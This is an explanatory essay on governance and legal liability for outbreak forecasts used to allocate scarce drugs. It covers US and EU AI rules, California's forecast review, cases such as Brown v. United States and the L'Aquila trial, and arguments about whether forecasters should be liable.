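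Some of this evidence applies poorly to outbreak forecasts. Green's cases mostly involve decisions about individuals, which a judge or police officer makes quickly and whose outcome may never become clear. A state's flu forecast comes out once a week, a reviewer can compare it with forty others, and the true number is known within weeks. Reviewers also catch faults unrelated to predictive skill. Bosse and colleagues deleted a few forecasts that were obviously errors, such as zeros everywhere, and a person who reads the news would have known that Ohio's jump in deaths in February 2021 was a backlog.

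Green cites an encouraging exception in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also notes that people use algorithms better if they commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the algorithm's, and a health agency could adopt this practice at no cost.

Still, the British press conference of October 2020 fits his argument well. Several experienced people handled the chart projecting 4,000 deaths a day, and a lower estimate already existed, yet the old curve was shown on television.

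An agency can check whether its staff improve on a forecast by logging the changes they make to it. Suppose a state uses a forecast to divide a drug among its regions for 20 weeks, and staff change the division in eight of them. Over those eight weeks, 300 patients go without the drug, compared with 240 under the original division. The changes made things worse, and the state should restrict them to cases such as errors in the reported data. This comparison works only if clinics record the patients they turn away, and eight weeks is a short trial. Without a log, though, staff would probably remember mainly the weeks when they were right.

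Green wants the main check to come before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval. An agency could do this in the summer for a flu model it plans to use in December, but not in the second week of an epidemic.

### How California checked its forecasts

California's health department has come fairly close to this kind of institutional review, though it did the review afterwards. In June 2020 the state opened a public website, the California COVID Assessment Tool, which displayed and archived several groups' estimates side by side, along with an ensemble. In a 2023 article, Lauren White and colleagues at the department scored the archived forecasts of hospital patients in each county through the Alpha, Delta and Omicron periods.

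Some individual models consistently did better than the ensemble after adjustment for missing forecasts, but no model was best in every county. The ensemble did worse in small counties, partly because fewer teams forecast for them. An official in a rural county who had read that ensembles usually perform best would therefore have had good reason to trust one of the weaker forecasts.

The review had limits. Department staff were judging a tool that their own department ran. They ranked the models by mean absolute error, which measures only the error of the central estimate, so the ranking doesn't show which models' intervals a hospital could have relied on. The results also came out after the waves they covered. But the department published its finding that its own ensemble was weak in places, which a county could use in the next epidemic.

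### Antivirals and the American rules

A forecast can almost entirely determine a decision. For example, a hypothetical state has 20,000 courses of a flu antiviral to distribute. A machine learning model forecasts next week's hospital admissions in each region, and the state ships the drug in proportion. The model forecasts that the eastern region will have 10% of admissions, so the region gets 2,000 courses. It actually has 16% of admissions and should have received 3,200. Some patients there go without the drug while courses sit unused elsewhere.

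The main American rule is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classifies an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition covers human health, and a system can meet it even if a human reviews the output.

The antiviral model is high-impact by that test because its output determines the shipments, which affect who gets treated. If officials considered the forecast alongside stocks, pharmacy reports and the share of older residents, they could argue that it was not a principal basis for their decisions. That argument would be weak if the final shipments matched the forecast every week.

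The memorandum binds federal agencies, not state health departments. It would apply if the federal health department used the model to divide a national stockpile, as it divided antibody treatments in 2021. If the CDC only published the forecast and a state used it to decide where to ship drugs, the CDC could reasonably argue that it had made no decision about allocating them. The memorandum would then not cover the model, even if the forecast contained the same error.

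A federal agency with a high-impact system has to follow seven minimum practices. The right-hand column applies each of them to the antivirals.

| Minimum practice | What it would mean for the antiviral forecast |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Replay past seasons with the data available at the time and count the patients each division would have left without the drug |
| Impact assessment | State the purpose, the data and who could lose out, and have someone outside the project review it |
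| Continuing monitoring | Score the forecast every week, by region |
| Training for operators | Teach staff what the intervals mean and when the data are incomplete |
| Human oversight and a fail-safe | Name the official who can stop a shipment, and fall back on a simple rule such as last week's admissions |
| Remedies or appeals | Let a region or clinic ask for an urgent review of its share |
| Feedback from users and the public | Ask pharmacies and patient groups where the drug ran out |

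The list is sensible, and appeals would have helped the eastern region most, since its clinics would have known within days that they were running out. But the memorandum sets no minimum accuracy. An agency could test a model, record that it performed poorly and keep using it, provided an official accepted the risk. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, and a waiver would be easiest to justify during an epidemic. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place or stop using the systems.

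Federal agencies must also publish an inventory of how they use AI. The health department's past lists include tools similar to outbreak forecasts, such as a CDC system that nowcasts weekly suicide deaths and one that finds cooling towers in aerial photographs during Legionnaires' disease outbreaks. An entry gives a tool's purpose, which helps journalists and members of Congress learn that it exists, but doesn't give interval coverage or a comparison with a baseline. Because the inventory lists the agency's own uses, a model that a university or company submits to a forecast hub may have no entry of its own, even if the CDC displays its forecasts.

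A 2023 California law requires an inventory of "high-risk" automated systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on access to health care. The antiviral model seems to fit this definition. But the news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had reported having no such systems, although California's prisons used scores to predict reoffending. An inventory that relies on agencies to classify their own tools will probably miss many high-risk ones.

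### The same forecast under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the stand-alone uses that qualify. The list is exhaustive, so a dangerous use that isn't on it is not high-risk under this part of the law. Two entries come close to covering decisions about antivirals. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether a person is eligible for essential services, including health care. Point 5(d) covers systems that dispatch emergency first response services or prioritize their dispatch, including medical aid.

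The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for consultation in May, deals with forecasting directly. A system that predicts a need for emergency services falls under point 5(d) only if it is "specifically intended to be used to decide when or where to dispatch" them. The draft's examples concern fires and floods, and small differences of design put them in different classes:

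- A model of how a wildfire might spread, with no link to sending out crews, is not on the list.
- A system that predicts the fire and also triggers the dispatch of crews, or clearly recommends where staff should go, is high-risk.
- A system that interprets weather risk to help place firefighters in advance is on the list but exempt, because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities.

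The antiviral model is probably not high-risk in the EU, although it would be high-impact in an American federal agency. Sending antivirals to regional pharmacies is not obviously an emergency first response, and a regional forecast does not judge any individual's eligibility. The EU classification would change if the state used the model to send out mobile medical teams, which looks much more like point 5(d). It would also change if the model ranked patients for the drug, since the draft treats a system that shares out scarce home-care hours among eligible people as high-risk under point 5(a).

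The European Commission also states that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list, and that a provider can't take a use off it by adding a human reviewer. Yet the third fire system is exempt in large part because a human confirms its suggestions. This is consistent on paper because the exemption depends on the system doing only preparatory work. But when a tired commander approves every suggestion, the system is in effect making the decision, and Green's evidence suggests that this will happen often.

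Even for systems listed in Annex III, the AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had come out. A European health ministry that used a machine learning model to dispatch medical teams in December 2026 would therefore have none of the Act's high-risk duties to meet for that use.

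Both sets of rules apply only to AI, but most of the forecasts that misled governments in 2020 and 2021 came from other kinds of model. The European definition of AI excludes a spreadsheet that repeats last week's number, and may not cover a mechanistic model built by hand. An agency could therefore avoid the paperwork by choosing an older method, even if it were less accurate.

### Brown v. United States

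In November 1980 a storm struck Massachusetts lobster boats on Georges Bank, a fishing ground far offshore, and four men died. The National Weather Service had not forecast the storm's strength, and a government weather buoy in the area had a faulty wind sensor that nobody had repaired. The men's families sued, and a trial judge found the government negligent.

The appeals court reversed the judgment in *Brown v. United States* (1986). Americans can sue the federal government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function". The court called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability" that requires judgment. It also treated the quality of the government's forecasting system as a policy choice. If courts could award damages whenever better equipment would have improved a forecast, judges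 would in effect set the Weather Service's budget.

The exclusion does not protect everything officials do. In 1955 the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a lighthouse whose light the Coast Guard had let fail, because once the Coast Guard chose to run the light, it had to take care to keep it working. A broken buoy is similar to a broken lighthouse, which is the families' strongest argument. But a forecaster has to judge how much a missing reading matters given all the others, and keeping a lighthouse lit requires no such judgment.

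Two years after *Brown*, the Supreme Court clarified the test in *Berkovitz v. United States*. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family argued that federal officials had licensed it without the safety data their own rules required. The court let the case go ahead. Immunity covers officials' policy choices, but not the breach of a specific mandatory rule, because the rule leaves officials no discretion.

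A federal agency that ships antivirals based on forecasts is almost certainly immune from suit over its choice of model, its choice of a cheap data system over a good one, or a decision to favour rural regions. It would be exposed to liability if staff broke a binding rule against shipping on data from fewer than 80% of hospitals. This gives agencies a bad incentive to avoid writing firm rules, since those without them are the hardest to sue.

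The state's liability in the example would depend on its own law. Many states protect discretionary decisions in a similar way, and California's code does so explicitly for public employees. In a declared health emergency, the federal PREP Act also shields the people who plan and run a programme of drugs or vaccines from almost all claims except those for wilful misconduct. In January 2021 the federal health department argued that this protection could cover a deliberate decision to give a scarce product to some people before others. That reading would apply to the decision affecting the eastern region's patients, but courts don't have to accept it.

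### The L'Aquila trial

Italian prosecutors went further than any American court. For months in early 2009, small earthquakes shook the city of L'Aquila, and a local technician alarmed people by predicting a large one. A government commission of experts met in the city on 31 March. In a television interview recorded that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, said the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, a claim that seismology does not support. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April a strong earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims had given up their habit of going outdoors after a tremor because the experts had reassured them.

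In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors argued that the experts had assessed the risk carelessly and let false reassurance reach the public. Many news reports instead presented the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

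The final result separates two kinds of conduct that the first verdict had treated alike. The scientists had said that a large earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out, and the courts ultimately did not punish them when one occurred. De Bernardinis made a claim to the public that the science did not support, and people acted on it. A health official who receives a forecast with a 4% chance of a surge and announces that there will be none is in much the same position as De Bernardinis. So is a forecaster who tweets that there will be no second wave, as India's did in March 2021.

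Prison seems a poor response even to De Bernardinis's mistake. His superior had arranged the meeting to calm the public, and had described it as a media operation in a recorded phone call that later came out. As in Green's Detroit example, the person who made the statement took more of the blame than the people who had set up the situation.

### When a company's free model leads

A company's model can now be the best forecast available, as Google's was for American flu in the 2025–26 season. In a median ensemble of dozens of models, it can hardly affect the result. It has more influence if the organisers weight the models by past scores. In the earlier weighting example, the best of three models got about 70% of the weight, so the combined forecast would be largely one team's work. If the state with the antivirals drops the ensemble and ships according to the best model's forecast, that model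 alone guides the shipments.

A company that provides forecasts for free may owe the state very little, because without a contract it has not promised any particular level of accuracy or agreed to keep forecasting. Google stopped publishing Flu Trends in 2015, and the best COVID-19 case forecaster at the US hub left in June 2021, just before the Delta wave.

American courts have disagreed about when information counts as a product whose maker is liable for defects. In the 1980s they held the publisher of aeronautical charts liable for crashes, even in a case where its chart accurately reproduced a government procedure. In 1991 an appeals court refused to do the same for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers ate mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court treated the charts as technical tools, like a compass, and the book as ideas. A published table of flu forecasts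 with prediction intervals and a warning is probably closer to the book, whereas software that reads the forecasts and prints shipping labels is closer to the chart.

European law makes a similar distinction. Under a new product liability directive, people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive applies to products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. It does not treat information itself as a product, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It would therefore probably cover a paid allocation program but not a forecast in a public data file. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

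In Google's system, a language model writes the forecasting programs and a search selects among them, so there may be no employee who chose the rule that produced a strange number for the eastern region. That shouldn't excuse the company, because its staff still chose the data, the score and the version to submit. But explaining the number may take days, and a state needs the explanation before the next shipment.

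Hubs and agencies could set conditions for entry without waiting for any court. Reasonable ones would be that a contributor:

- names a person who will answer questions during the season;
- reports a known fault as soon as it finds one, and says which past forecasts it affects;
- announces changes of method and gives notice before it stops;
- keeps each week's program and data so that an outsider can rerun them;
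- discloses any business that depends on the forecast, such as selling hospital software.

A large company could meet these duties easily, but they could drive away a graduate student who forecasts in spare time. A hub could apply the lighter duties to everyone and the full set only to models whose forecasts an agency uses on their own or weights heavily. The agency would still be responsible for choosing the model. It would be unfair to hold a company responsible for a state's drug distribution, which it never agreed to run, just because it came first in a forecasting contest.

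### Whether forecasters should be liable

One argument against liability is that even good forecasts sometimes miss. If a perfectly calibrated team issues weekly 95% intervals for fifty states over 26 weeks, about 65 of the 1,300 outcomes will fall outside them. If each miss could lead to a lawsuit, a university's lawyers would tell the team to stop forecasting, and the ensemble would lose a well-calibrated contributor.

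Teams that stayed would have reason to forecast too high, because patients who go without a bed may sue, but nobody sues over an empty ward. Italy may have seen similar overcaution after the L'Aquila verdict, which led the head of the national risk commission to resign in protest. Three months later, after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, officials urged residents to spend a night outdoors for fear of a larger one, which didn't come. Caution after a tremor can be reasonable, and one episode is weak evidence. But constant overwarning would do harm in public health, because people stop listening and precautions such as closing schools cause harm themselves.

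The case for liability starts with the patient in the eastern region who never got the drug. The federal government is immune if it made a policy choice, and the state probably is too. The company provided its information for free. The pharmacist had no drug to hand out, and the official who signed the shipment followed the model as instructed. Everyone can blame someone else, as Green predicts. An agency that never pays damages for its errors also has less reason to spend money on checking forecasts before it uses them. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* reports on a 2026 commentary in which the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that agencies are already using AI tools without adequate vetting.

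Even without the immunities, lawsuits would do little for that patient, because it is hard to prove what caused the harm. Suppose that 5% of high-risk patients end up in hospital without the antiviral and 3% with it. Of every five untreated patients who are admitted, the drug would have kept two out of hospital. Each of the five can therefore show only a 40% chance that the drug would have prevented their admission, and an American civil court normally requires more than 50%. All five would lose, although the shortage put two of them in hospital.

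The argument that liability would silence forecasters is convincing when the liability is for being wrong. It is much weaker when the liability is for hiding a known fault, breaking a mandatory rule or telling the public something the forecast doesn't support. A careful forecaster can avoid all of these, and *Berkovitz* and the final L'Aquila judgment both support this distinction. The weakness of this approach is that an agency can avoid liability by never adopting a mandatory rule. A legislature would have to write a few such rules itself, for example that no agency may allocate drugs using a forecast it has not scored against a baseline, and give an auditor the power to check compliance.
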